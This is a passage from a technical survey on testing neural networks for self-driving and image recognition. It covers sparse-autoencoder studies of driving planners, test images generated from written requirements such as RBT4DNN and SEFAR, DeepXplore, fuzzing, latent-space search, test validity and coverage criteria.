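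Two studies from 2026 applied sparse autoencoders to networks that plan a car's path directly from camera images. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues studied a planner with one front camera. Groups of features matched the planned route (left, right or straight) with 98.3 per cent accuracy. The route is one of the planner's inputs, which makes this result less impressive.

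Their test of individual features is more informative. They edited images to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. Separately, they amplified each of those features and measured the effect on braking. Amplifying a feature that becomes stronger when a light turns red ought to increase braking. The effect was in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17. An engineer could not safely predict a feature's effect on braking from its response to a red light. The tests also used recorded drives, so the planner's choices never affected what happened next.

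Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, examined two other driving networks. In one, removing the rear camera did not change the features, which suggests that the network had learned not to use it. An engineer relying on that camera would not learn this from an overall driving score.

Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features in the other network, which raised its driving score from 0.496 to 0.593. The car had fewer collisions and stayed on the road more often, but its progress score fell from 0.64 to 0.54. The overall gain is hard to interpret. The network scored 0.524 without an autoencoder and 0.552 with a larger autoencoder and no features switched off, so the score can rise even when no faulty concept is removed. They chose the three features for their influence on the network's scores and did not identify what the features represent. They also did not report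 the effect of switching off three other features.

The most useful result for testing is that features responding to a car ahead also influenced the network's score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often queue at red lights. A network that relies on the queue might run a red light when the road ahead is empty. Engineers can test for this with pairs of scenes that show the same red light with and without a car in front.

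## Generating tests from written requirements

To test a driving network on particular scenes, engineers need images of those scenes, and some of the most important scenes are rare in any dataset. For ordinary software, engineers can construct test cases from specified requirements without needing the source code, an approach that Yang, Huang and Cui (2025) define in *Requirements-Based Test Generation*. For a trained component, this means producing images that satisfy a requirement's precondition and checking the network's output against the postcondition. In 2025, researchers at the University of Virginia published a method for doing this called RBT4DNN, short for requirements-based testing of deep neural networks.

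### From a sentence to a verdict

A requirement in RBT4DNN has the form "if precondition, then the component shall postcondition". Engineers write the precondition with terms from a *glossary*, a fixed list of features that are either present in an image or absent, and join them with "and", "or" and "not". One requirement, for a network that drives a simulated car, is:

If a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane, then the component shall not accelerate.

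The network takes an image from a forward-facing camera and outputs two numbers, one for acceleration and one for steering. RBT4DNN turns the sentence into tests as follows:

1. A program labels every image in an existing dataset with glossary terms. For driving images, it uses a scene graph, which lists the objects in a scene and how they are arranged. If the camera car is in lane 1, lane 2 is to the left of lane 1, and car 17 is in lane 2, the program works out that car 17 is in the lane to the left. For photographs of faces and animals, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about each term instead.
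2. The program keeps only the images whose labels satisfy the precondition. "Within 10 metres" covers three distance labels (under 4 metres, 4 to 7, and 7 to 10), and any of them will do. All the terms have to be true of the same vehicle.
3. Engineers fine-tune an image generator on these images, using the precondition as the caption for each.
4. The generator produces new images from the same caption, starting each one from different random noise.
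5. The network processes the new images, and a program checks each output. In this example, a test fails if the acceleration is above zero.

The postcondition serves as the test oracle, so nobody has to label the new images. This works only if the images satisfy the precondition.

The researchers started from FLUX.1-dev, a generator with 12 billion weights. It is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by a caption. Adjusting all those weights would be expensive, so they used *low-rank adaptation*, which leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

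W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 16 columns and A 16 rows. Training then adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Fine-tuning for one driving requirement took about 80 minutes on a single graphics processor.

### The requirement and the traffic law

The example comes from section 46.2-816 of the Virginia Code, which forbids drivers from following another vehicle more closely than is reasonable for the speed, the traffic and the condition of the road. A program can't check whether a distance is reasonable, so the researchers replaced this rule with a requirement that applies in fewer situations and is easier to satisfy.

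The requirement's precondition is stricter than the law's. It applies only within 10 metres of the vehicle ahead, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds, whereas on a motorway even 25 metres may be too close. The postcondition is weaker than the law's because the network passes if it holds its speed, while a driver who is too close has to open the gap, usually by slowing down.

A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one when the requirement is weaker than the law. Suppose the law is P ⇒ Q and the requirement is P′ ⇒ Q′, where P′ implies P and Q implies Q′. Whenever P′ is true and Q′ is false, P is true and Q is false, so every violation of the requirement also violates the law. A pass proves much less, because a network can pass while breaking the law, for example by staying 5 metres behind a lorry at a steady 100 km/h.

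The argument fails in slow traffic, because P′ no longer implies P. At 5 km/h, 10 metres is a gap of about seven seconds, and a driver pulling away behind another car breaks no law. The requirement therefore needs a minimum speed. A single image doesn't show how fast the camera car is moving, so engineers would have to take the speed from the simulator's records and fine-tune the generator only on images recorded above that minimum.

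### How well the images match

The researchers wrote 23 requirements for four collections of images.

| Images | Requirements | Example of a precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 6 | A 7 with very thick strokes | label as 7 |
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | 6 | A person with eyeglasses and a hat | label as eyeglasses |
| Simulated driving (SGSM) | 7 | A red or yellow light for the car's lane | decelerate |
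| Animals and objects (ImageNet) | 4 | One animal with hooves, four legs, and fur or hair | label as some kind of hoofed animal |

The main study covered the first 19. To check the generated images, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each glossary term and combined their outputs. By this measure, 91.9 per cent of the images met their precondition. The average was 95.2 per cent for faces but 82.3 per cent for driving scenes, and it fell to 65 per cent for "the car is in the leftmost lane and not at an intersection". The researchers looked at four of the images rejected for that requirement, and three clearly showed the car in the correct lane, so the true share is probably higher.

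The researchers also ran the classifiers on original images whose labels satisfied the preconditions. The classifiers accepted 94.8 per cent of the driving images but only 85.2 per cent of the faces, a lower share than of the generated faces. Wrong labels explain some of this. The researchers examined ten rejected photographs labelled as having eyeglasses and wavy hair, and found that one person had no glasses and four did not have wavy hair. The difference may also arise because the generator produces unusually clear examples. If so, the tests may be easier for the network than real photographs.

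Fine-tuning made the generated driving scenes look much more like the matching images in the dataset. For the requirement about the vehicle ahead, a measure that is lower when two sets of images look more alike fell from 0.149 without fine-tuning, when FLUX was given just the caption, to 0.036 with it. For faces, the average improvement was only about 1 per cent, probably because FLUX had already learned from many faces.

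Engineers whose images resemble ordinary photographs might therefore try prompting alone, but they would still need to check the results. In a test with 199 varied prompts, *EPIC* (2026) broke each prompt into separate conditions and had a vision-language model score how likely each image was to meet them. Images from a single prompt averaged 81 out of 100, and images from EPIC, which checks and corrects its results, averaged 89. If each of four conditions held independently in 81 per cent of images, all four would hold in 43 per cent.

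### Counting the false alarms

The researchers generated 1,000 tests for each requirement and repeated the experiment ten times. The tests exposed failures for 17 of the 19 requirements, though for many of these, failures were rare. Four of the seven driving requirements had pass rates of 99.7 per cent or more. The other three, which concerned the vehicle ahead, the red light and the green light, had pass rates below 90 per cent.

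A failed test is a false alarm if its image doesn't satisfy the precondition. The researchers estimated the rate of false alarms as

(1 − m) × (1 − p),

where p is the share of tests that the network passed and m is the share of failed tests whose images met the precondition. To find m, several of the researchers independently inspected 30 failed tests in each of the ten cases with a pass rate below 90 per cent. (Two requirements for faces appear twice, because the researchers trained one generator with human labels and another with automatic ones.) They disagreed about the precondition in only 1.7 per cent of the 300 images. If 40 per cent of tests fail and 29 of the 30 inspected images meet the precondition, the estimate is 1/30 × 0.4, or 1.3 per cent. All ten estimates were below 11.5 per cent.

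That figure is easy to misread because it is a share of all tests, including those that passed. For the green-light requirement, the estimate was 11.3 per cent, yet none of the 30 failed images inspected met the precondition, so all 30 were false alarms. An engineer sorting through failures needs to know the share of failures that are false alarms, 1 − m, which was 100 per cent in that case.

The estimated false-alarm rate also can't be higher than the failure rate, so a requirement with a pass rate above 90 per cent must have a false-alarm rate below 10 per cent, even if every failure is a false alarm. The researchers did not inspect failures for those requirements, which make up 9 of the 17. The 17 also include the green-light requirement, so fewer have confirmed faults than it first appears.

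The calculation assumes that the 30 images are representative of all the failures. Even if all 30 meet the precondition, up to about 10 per cent of the others might not (at 95 per cent confidence). It also assumes that people can judge the precondition from the picture, which is hard when it depends on whether a car is 9.5 or 10.5 metres away. Finally, it assumes that the requirement is right, because a test counts as a true failure whenever the image meets the precondition, even if the network did something sensible.

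### The red light and the green light

The red-light requirement was that the component shall decelerate if a red or yellow light controls its lane. The network violated it very often. The inspected images showed a red light for the car's lane, but the light was too far away for a driver to need to slow down yet. The researchers concluded that a developer might add a distance to the requirement, such as "within 25 metres".

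Engineers should calculate that distance from the car's braking instead of choosing one that makes the failing tests pass. A car that brakes gently from 50 km/h, at 3 m/s², needs 32 metres to stop. With a limit of 25 metres, a network could pass every test and still have to brake harder than 3 m/s² at every red light. The requirement must also specify a speed, because a car already waiting at the light can't decelerate.

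The green-light requirement was that the component shall accelerate if its light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. All 30 inspected failures had a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. The researchers suspect that the generator had not learned the exact distance. They removed images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from its training data, fine-tuned it again and generated 1,000 new tests. Only one failed, and its image also did not meet the requirement's precondition. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.3 to 0.1 per cent.

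The fix lowers the rate, but it also leaves the generator with no examples in which the nearest vehicle is 20 metres ahead, although the requirement still applies there. The new tests are therefore less likely to reveal a network that wrongly hesitates behind a car at that distance, and the lower rate doesn't reflect this gap. Engineers who change the training data in this way should either narrow the precondition to match or test the missing distances separately.

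A case study with ImageNet raised another question about what a requirement means. One requirement was that an image of a single animal with an exoskeleton, antennae and six legs shall be labelled as some kind of insect. Of the failures, 36.3 per cent were common to all three classifiers tested. In these shared failures, the classifiers often answered "daisy" or "cardoon", and a typical image showed a moth sitting on a daisy. ImageNet has classes for both moths and daisies, so it isn't obvious that "daisy" is wrong. The estimated false-alarm rate was 2.3 per cent of all tests, and no more than 6.3 per cent of tests failed, which implies that at least a third of the failures were false alarms.

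### What the generator can't supply

RBT4DNN needs a separate generator for each requirement. When the researchers trained one generator on several requirements for digits, fewer of its images met the preconditions. At 80 minutes each, training generators for 200 driving requirements would take about 11 days on one graphics processor, a small expense for a car maker. Inspecting 30 failures per requirement would mean checking up to 6,000 images, and each image would need several reviewers.

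A mistake in the labels can also affect every later step. Suppose the labelling program assigns cars on a bend to the wrong lane. The filter then selects the wrong images, the generator learns to make more like them, and a classifier trained on the same labels classifies the generated images as correct. The mistake is likely to go unnoticed unless a person looks at the images.

In the experiment with faces, images from generators trained with human labels and with automatic labels met the preconditions about equally often (95.5 and 95.2 per cent). But the pass rates for people with a moustache and for bald people fell below 90 per cent only with the automatic labels. The choice of labeller could therefore have changed an engineer's conclusion about the network.

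The researchers fine-tuned the generator to imitate 10,885 driving images, all from one simulated town. They call its images realistic in the sense that they resemble the simulation, so the results don't establish how the network would perform on a real road. The network had also learned from simulated driving, and anything missing from both sets of images would probably be missing from the tests.

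Generated tests would be most useful for rare preconditions, but these also have the fewest examples to learn from. The experiments on digits and faces deliberately used combinations that occurred in less than about 1 per cent of the images, which left fewer than 300 examples for some requirements. Low-rank adaptation still worked with that few. With only three images of a person in a wheelchair at dusk, however, a generator would probably produce little more than variations on those three.

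### Varying what the requirement leaves open

A requirement about the vehicle ahead doesn't mention its colour, so changing the colour should not affect the result. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, test for this by editing images instead of generating new ones. Some of the team also worked on RBT4DNN, and they reused its network, requirements and generators for driving.

The method starts with 100 images that meet the precondition and for which the network gives an acceptable output. An image editor changes one feature in each image ten times, which gives 1,000 tests. A vision-language model then compares the failed images with the originals and describes the differences, and a program groups similar descriptions. The next round tests the most common differences on their own. Engineers supply an initial tree of features (for example, vehicle type and colour, with specific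 types and colours below them), but the tool can add to it. It found that teal vehicles caused failures, although teal was not in the initial tree.

For the requirement about the vehicle ahead, the failure rates were:

| Change to the vehicle ahead | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Green | 39.7% |
| Blue | 11.3% |
| Truck | 10.5% |
| Green truck | 25.5% |

Mozumder and colleagues don't explain why green is so much worse. The network might associate green in the middle of the image with a green light, which would be worth testing.

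Changing the background had an even larger effect. One requirement was that the car shall not steer left if it is in the leftmost lane and not at an intersection. In the RBT4DNN study, the network passed at least 99.7 per cent of the tests for this requirement, but when the editor changed the background freely, the same network passed only 9.7 per cent. The original tests probably missed these failures because their images resembled the town in the dataset.

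Some of those failures may be trivial. The postcondition for steering has no tolerance, so an output even slightly left of zero is a violation. The network's mean squared error for steering was 0.010, so errors of around 0.1 were typical even on familiar images. On a straight road, the correct output is close to zero, and a small shift could turn a pass into a failure without putting the car in danger. Engineers could check how many failures are trivial by setting a limit for how far left the car may steer and counting the violations again.

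According to the classifiers, 93.4 per cent of the edited images still met their preconditions. On average, 16.3 per cent of tests failed, but Mozumder and colleagues left out combinations of requirement and feature that had produced no failures in the first round, so this average overstates how often a change to an irrelevant feature causes a failure. They also tried the method on two rovers. A network that finds big rocks in images of Mars failed 2.4 per cent of the tests with an added dust storm, a condition absent from its dataset.

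### Other ways to start from a requirement

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) presents HyNeA, a tool meant to avoid the work of preparing a generator for each purpose. HyNeA adapts a diffusion model to each individual image, so it needs neither a specially prepared dataset nor large-scale retraining. This would help most with preconditions that have too few examples for fine-tuning.

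Other tools turn written rules into whole traffic scenes for a simulator instead of single images. An early one, *TARGET* (2023), used the language model GPT-4 to convert rules from the Texas Driver Handbook into scenes. It tried each of the 54 rules it supported on eight simulated maps, though some rules can't be tested on every map because the signs and road markings differ. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) uses a language model to turn a traffic law into limits on the scene, then an evolutionary algorithm to search within those limits for cases that are likely to make the car misbehave. Its evaluation used ten regulations and the Apollo driving system. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers the earlier step of deriving the requirements from traffic law.

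Engineers can also take the scene and the oracle from different documents. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) reconstructed scenes from 100 US crash reports and used California traffic rules to judge how the driving system Autoware behaved in them. Crash reports describe situations that really occurred, but only ones that ended in a crash. The survey *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises generators based on crash reports and regulations for concentrating on rare cases and neglecting the common driving situations that broader testing also needs.

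With simulated scenes, engineers could take speeds and positions from the simulator. They could then apply the rule about the vehicle ahead only to cars travelling above 30 km/h and check the 10-metre distance exactly, without relying on a generator to learn the distance or a person to estimate it.

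## Generating tests by altering and searching inputs

Engineers can also generate tests without writing a requirement for each one, by altering images they already have and searching for versions that the network gets wrong. This search can find thousands of failures in a few hours. But nobody has labelled the new images, and some no longer show what the originals showed.

### Judging an output without a label

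Engineers call the lack of a test oracle for new inputs the *oracle problem*. They have three ways to avoid labelling every altered image by hand:

- They can run several networks built for the same task and look for disagreements. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one is wrong.
- They can run one network on two related inputs. A *metamorphic relation* specifies how a known change to the input must change the output.
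- They can make only changes that leave the right answer as it was, such as darkening the image slightly, and reuse the original label.

Mirroring a road scene gives a simple metamorphic relation for steering. If f(x) is the steering angle in degrees, positive to the right, and m(x) is the mirrored image, the two angles should roughly cancel out:

|f(x) + f(m(x))| ≤ 2

The 2 is a tolerance, since no trained network is perfectly symmetrical. With invented outputs, three scenes might give:

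| Scene | Original | Mirrored | Sum (absolute) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend to the right | 6° right | 5° left | 1° | Pass |
| Bend to the right, with shadows | 6° right | 1° left | 5° | Fail |
| Straight road with two lanes | 0° | 4° right | 4° | Fail |

In the second scene, at least one of the two angles is wrong, although the relation can't show which. The third failure is a false alarm because, in a country that drives on the right, mirroring puts the car in the lane for oncoming traffic, so steering right is sensible. Engineers could avoid this by using the relation only on single-lane roads. A network that always outputs zero would pass all these tests, so engineers still need some labelled images.

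DeepTest, a tool that Tian, Pei and colleagues published in 2018, added rain, fog, blur and other changes to road images and kept the human driver's recorded steering angle as the right answer. It set the tolerance from the network's own accuracy:

(θ − θ′)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ is the driver's angle, θ′ is the network's output for the altered image, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and engineers choose λ. The simulated driving network in the previous section had an MSE of 0.010 for steering, so λ = 4 would allow errors of up to 0.2. A less accurate network gets a wider tolerance, so the number of violations is a poor way to compare two networks.

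### DeepXplore

Much of this research began with *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a tool that alters inputs until networks built for the same task give different outputs. They tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks, including driving, recognising photographs and detecting malware. In one example, a driving network correctly steered left for the original image but right, into a guardrail, when the tool darkened the image slightly.

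The search starts from an unlabelled image that all the networks assign to the same class c. It picks one network, j, at random and changes the image x to increase

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ fₙ(x), summed over every network k except j.

Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and fₙ(x) is the activation of a neuron n that no test has activated yet. The first two terms steer the search towards inputs on which network j disagrees with the others, and the third steers it towards inputs that activate n.

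Suppose three networks each assign a probability of 0.9 to "car" for the same photograph. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the values Pei and colleagues used for photographs, the total starts at 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a darker version lowers the chosen network's probability to 0.3 and the other two to 0.8, and raises the unused neuron's output from 0 to 0.5, the total becomes 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.35. The program calculates the gradient of this total with respect to every pixel, takes a step in that direction, and repeats until the networks disagree.

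Following the gradient without limits would produce speckled noise, so the tool restricts the changes. It can brighten or darken the whole image by the same amount, cover one small rectangle, or add several tiny black patches that resemble dirt on the lens. When limited to lighting changes, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each driving network from 2,000 starting images.

The search finds inputs on which the networks disagree, but someone still has to decide which network is wrong. Pei and colleagues suggest a majority vote. But all three driving networks learned from the same recordings, so they probably all make some of the same errors, and the search can't find those. The search also needs networks that differ enough. When the training data of two digit classifiers differed by a single image, it found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

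DeepXplore also introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates:

neuron coverage = (neurons with activation above t for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

According to the paper's explanation, a neuron counts as covered if at least one input activates it, although the printed formula requires every input to do so. If a test set pushes 250 of a network's 1,000 neurons above the threshold t, its neuron coverage is 25 per cent.

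Pei and colleagues compared neuron coverage with ordinary code coverage, using ten randomly chosen inputs per network. The inputs executed every line of code for all 15 networks, but neuron coverage ranged from 0.3 per cent for a large photograph classifier to 33.1 per cent for a small digit classifier. This is good evidence that code coverage is useless here, but weaker evidence for neuron coverage, because a lower number isn't necessarily more informative and the result depends on the threshold, which was 0.75 after scaling.

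They also ran the search without the coverage term to measure its effect. In three runs on digits, including the term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements found by about 10 to 14 per cent. It also increased the "diversity" of the images by 7 to 30 per cent, but diversity was measured as the average difference in pixels between each new image and its starting image. The increase therefore shows that the search changed the images more, not that it found more kinds of fault.

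### Fuzzing

In ordinary software testing, *fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. *Coverage-guided* fuzzing keeps the altered inputs that make the program do something new and alters them again. For an image classifier, it works like this:

1. Engineers put labelled images that the network classifies correctly into a queue. These are the *seeds*.
2. The fuzzer picks an image from the queue.
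3. It mutates the image, for example by adding fog or motion blur.
4. It runs the network on the result. If the answer no longer matches the seed's label, the fuzzer saves the image as a failure.
5. If the answer is still right but the network's activity is new by some coverage criterion, the fuzzer adds the image to the queue. Otherwise it discards the image.
6. It goes back to step 2 until the queue is empty or time runs out.

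A mutated image can return to the queue, so changes accumulate. An image may get darker, then foggy, then blurred, while keeping the seed's label.

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) tested how much the choices in steps 2 and 5 matter. The study combined three ways to pick seeds with seven coverage criteria on four image datasets, including one of German traffic signs, and ran each of the 84 combinations for 15,000 rounds.

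The method of picking seeds greatly affected how many of them led to a failure. TensorFuzz, an early fuzzer for neural networks, chooses among the five newest images in the queue and one random image, so it keeps altering descendants of the same few seeds. On average, only 7 per cent of its seeds led to a failure. DeepHunter, which makes an image less likely to be picked each time it is used, reached 65 per cent. Vekariya and colleagues capped the number of mutations per original seed at about 100 and reached 78 per cent. A fuzzer that leaves most seeds unused is a poor choice for an engineer who has paid to collect rare night scenes.

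The coverage criteria differed mainly in cost. The fastest measures how far an image's encoding lies from the average encoding of its class, and it took about 128 minutes per run. Neuron coverage took 8.7 times as long, or nearly 19 hours. The slowest, which divides each neuron's normal range into sections and counts the sections reached, took more than two days. The tests covered similar amounts of behaviour whichever criterion guided the search. (Whether covering more behaviour also means finding more faults is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

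Retraining on the failures raised accuracy on held-out fuzzed images by an average of 78 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the original test images by only 0.4 points. The 78-point gain is less impressive than it looks because the fuzzer saves only images that the network gets wrong. If the held-out images were also saved failures, the original network's accuracy on them was near zero. The fuzzer also doesn't use the pixel limits that earlier tools used to discard heavily altered images. Vekariya and colleagues had a good reason to omit these limits, since real fog changes every pixel, but without them the engineer has to check how much fog is acceptable.

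### Searching a space of features

A list of 5,000 failures doesn't tell an engineer which kinds of input cause trouble. DeepHyperion, which Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues introduced in 2021, fills in a map of features instead. For handwritten digits, it works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers choose features that a program can measure, such as how bold a digit is and how far it slants.
2. They divide each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells. One cell might hold bold digits that slant slightly to the left.
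3. The program describes each digit as a set of curves and mutates it by moving a point on a curve, so the result still looks like pen strokes.
4. It measures the new digit's features to find its cell, then runs the network and subtracts the highest wrong score from the score for the right class.
5. It keeps the digit if the cell is empty, or if this difference is smaller than for the digit already there.
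6. It picks another digit from the map and repeats.

Suppose the cell for bold, left-slanting digits holds a 5 with a difference of 0.4. A new 5 in the same cell with a difference of 0.1 replaces it, because the network is closer to getting it wrong. A later 5 with a difference of −0.2 is a failure. When the search ends, engineers can see which combinations of features produce failures and which cells are still empty. A cell may be empty because no input can fill it or because the search didn't reach it.

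A map like this can also show whether two features cause more failures together than separately. Mozumder and colleagues tested combinations with SEFAR, their image-editing tool. For the requirement not to steer left from the leftmost lane, changing the lighting made 29.1 per cent of tests fail, changing the traffic-light poles made 26.7 per cent fail, and changing both made 51.3 per cent fail. They conclude that combined changes amplify the weakness, but the evidence for this is thin because two independent causes would already make 48 per cent fail.

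DeepHyperion's main drawback is that it needs a model of the input. A few curves can describe a digit or the course of a road, but nobody has a comparable description of an ordinary street photograph.

### Searching the latent space of an image generator

A trained image generator can replace the hand-built model. It turns a list of numbers, called a *latent code*, into an image, and similar codes usually produce similar images. The set of all possible codes is the *latent space*. Searching this space avoids most of the speckle and noise that come from changing pixels directly.

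Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, describe a search for images on the boundary between two classes:

1. The generator draws an image of a chosen class, say an 8, from a random code. The search continues only if the network answers "8" with enough confidence.
2. The program finds the class with the next highest score, say "3".
3. It blends the code for the 8 with a code for a 3. A weight of 0 leaves the 8 unchanged, and higher weights mix in more of the 3.
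4. It looks for the smallest weight that changes the network's answer, by repeatedly halving the interval. If 0.5 changes the answer and 0.25 doesn't, it tries 0.375.
5. It discards images that differ too much from the starting image, and people judge the rest.

Random codes sometimes produce malformed images, so many generators use *truncation*, which pulls a code w towards the average code w̄:

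w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

If w = (3, −1) and w̄ = (1, 1), a ψ of 0.6 gives (2.2, −0.2). Lower values of ψ make the images more typical and less varied. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ, without any blending, until the network's prediction changed.

They conclude that blending finds faults at a higher rate than truncation alone. This holds for digits and small colour photographs with the best blending setting, but not for pictures of clothing. For clothing, truncation alone produced 25 valid failures from 93 random codes, while the most productive version of blending produced 22 from 169.

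*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) describes a faster method that avoids repeated adjustment. The method encodes a real image, picks real images of other classes as *anchors*, and moves the image's code part of the way towards each anchor. Each anchor gives one new image in a single step. Excluding the time to train the generator, generating and running 10,000 digit images took 8.7 seconds, compared with 38.3 seconds for Mimicry, an earlier tool that refines its blends step by step. On the same digit classifier, the new method found 2,982 failures, compared with 2,451 for Mimicry.

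Duan and colleagues count any change in the network's answer as a failure, though they acknowledge that a changed answer isn't definitely an error. Their method moves an image up to halfway towards an image of another class, and an 8 that has moved halfway towards a 9 may really have become a 9. They compared encodings from a separate vision model and found that their images stayed closer to the originals than those of the two rival tools. This closeness doesn't show that the correct answer is unchanged, because closing one small gap in a stroke can turn one digit into another. Their failure counts are best read as the number of candidates for inspection.

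Changing a single feature makes the right answer easier to determine. Detect, Chen and colleagues' tool for finding spurious features, uses two test oracles. If a feature can change the right answer, as adding glasses does for a glasses detector, the tool searches for the point where the network's answer flips, and a vision-language model relabels the image. If the feature is irrelevant, the tool keeps the original label and counts a drop of more than 40 per cent in the network's score as a failure.

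Chen and colleagues used Detect to compare two glasses detectors, with accuracies of 99.7 and 99.2 per cent. Of the generator settings that strongly affected the first detector, 65 per cent changed something relevant to glasses. For the second, only 41 per cent did, and the rest changed things like the width of the face or the light. Accuracy alone would have given an engineer little basis for choosing between the two. Detect took about 1.3 seconds per test on this task, compared with 97 seconds for Mimicry. On car detection, though, Mimicry got closer to the point where the detector's answer changes.

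### How many generated images are valid

A *valid test input* is a generated input that could occur in the operational design domain and still matches its label. For a digit classifier, a grey smear fails the first condition because it isn't a digit, and a clear 9 labelled "8" fails the second because the label is wrong. If the network's output differs from the label in either case, that isn't evidence of a fault in the network.

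Searching for failures tends to make this worse, because one of the easiest ways to make a network classify a picture of an 8 as a 9 is to turn the 8 into a 9. Nothing prevents a search algorithm from doing this unless someone adds a constraint.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2023), Riccio and Tonella had 220 people and two automatic checkers judge images from five generators on three classification tasks. The automatic checkers accepted 84 per cent of the images as valid, but the images did not always keep their expected label. The checkers agreed with people 78 per cent of the time and did worse on complex photographs, the kind of input most safety-relevant networks process.

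Better generators help more on some tasks than on others. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2025), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues compared three kinds of generator on five tasks, with 364 human evaluations. Simple autoencoders were good enough for handwritten digits. For detailed photographs, diffusion models produced more images that were valid and misclassified, but they need more computing power.

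In a more recent study by Merabishvili and colleagues, people inspected 25 images per setting that had changed the network's answer and passed automatic screening.

| Images | Valid without truncation | Valid with ψ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Clothing | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Small colour photographs | 13 of 25 | 17 of 25 |

Without truncation, people rejected more than half of the digits that the automatic screening had accepted. The improvement with truncation is probably real for digits, but with so few images, the one for photographs could easily be chance. Truncation also made the digits about a fifth less varied. Rejections increase the number of random codes needed for each usable test. Without truncation, 504 codes produced 11 valid failures for digits, or about one for every 46 codes.

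Image editing may do better, but the evidence is less direct, because SEFAR's developers relied mainly on classifiers to check the edited images. For the green-light requirement, the classifiers accepted only 71.4 per cent of images edited to change the density of the trees. Mozumder and colleagues looked at samples and thought the classifiers were too strict.

Like the false-alarm rate in the previous section, a validity rate is a share of all tests, not of the failures. If 934 of 1,000 images are valid, the average rate for SEFAR, and the network fails on 5 per cent of the valid ones, there are about 47 real failures. If it also fails on half of the 66 invalid images, that adds 33 false failures, or about 41 per cent of all failures.

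### Choosing a generator

The methods answer different questions, so the choice depends mainly on what the engineer wants to find out.

| Question | Method | Main cost | What to inspect by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do similar networks disagree? | DeepXplore | Two or more networks, with access to their weights | Which network is wrong |
| Does the network cope with fog, blur or poor light? | Fuzzing | About two hours to two days per run | Whether a person can still recognise the most heavily altered images |
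| Which combinations of features cause failures? | DeepHyperion | Building a model of the inputs | Whether the empty cells are impossible |
| Where does the answer change from one class to another? | Latent-space search | Training a generator, then discarding many images | Whether the image still shows the original class |
| Does an irrelevant feature affect the answer? | Detect or SEFAR | A generator or image editor, plus a vision-language model | Whether anything else changed too |

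For a pedestrian detector, fuzzing with fog, rain and darkness is probably the best place to start, because it needs only labelled images and some image filters. Engineers can set limits on the strength of each filter with the kind of human experiment that Hu and colleagues used for frost and blur. Editing single features is a sensible next step once engineers have used attribution maps or concepts to identify a suspect feature. Boundary search is harder to justify for this detector because it produces images of people partly changed into something else, which a car will rarely encounter.

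Whichever method they use, engineers should choose the images they inspect from the failures. The inspectors should not know the network's answer, and "What does this show?" is a better question than "Is this a pedestrian?", which invites them to agree. If two people give different answers for the same image, it has no clear right answer and should not be counted as a failure. It may still be worth keeping, because a car that meets such an object on the road has to respond to it.

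## Deciding when the tests are enough

A fuzzer can produce tests indefinitely, so engineers need a criterion for when to stop. For ordinary software, structural coverage is part of that criterion. Researchers have proposed many substitutes for structural coverage when testing neural networks, but the evidence for most of them is poor. Engineers can also plant faults and count how many their tests detect, or use a sample to estimate how often the component will fail in operation.

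### What a coverage criterion must do

A coverage criterion sets a list of things for the tests to exercise, such as every branch in a program. Coverage is the share they have exercised so far. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that any such measure needs three properties:

- Adding tests never lowers coverage. If test set Y contains every test in X, then f(X) ≤ f(Y).
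- Running the same tests in a different order gives the same coverage.
- Coverage has a known maximum, so engineers can tell how much is left to do.

Engineers rarely reach 100 per cent branch coverage, even in ordinary software, because some branches can never run. But they can look up which branches the tests missed and decide whether they matter.

Neuron coverage, which DeepXplore introduced, also has all three, because a neuron stays covered once a test has activated it. A criterion can therefore have the right form and still be unrelated to faults.

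### Activation ranges, surprise and feature combinations

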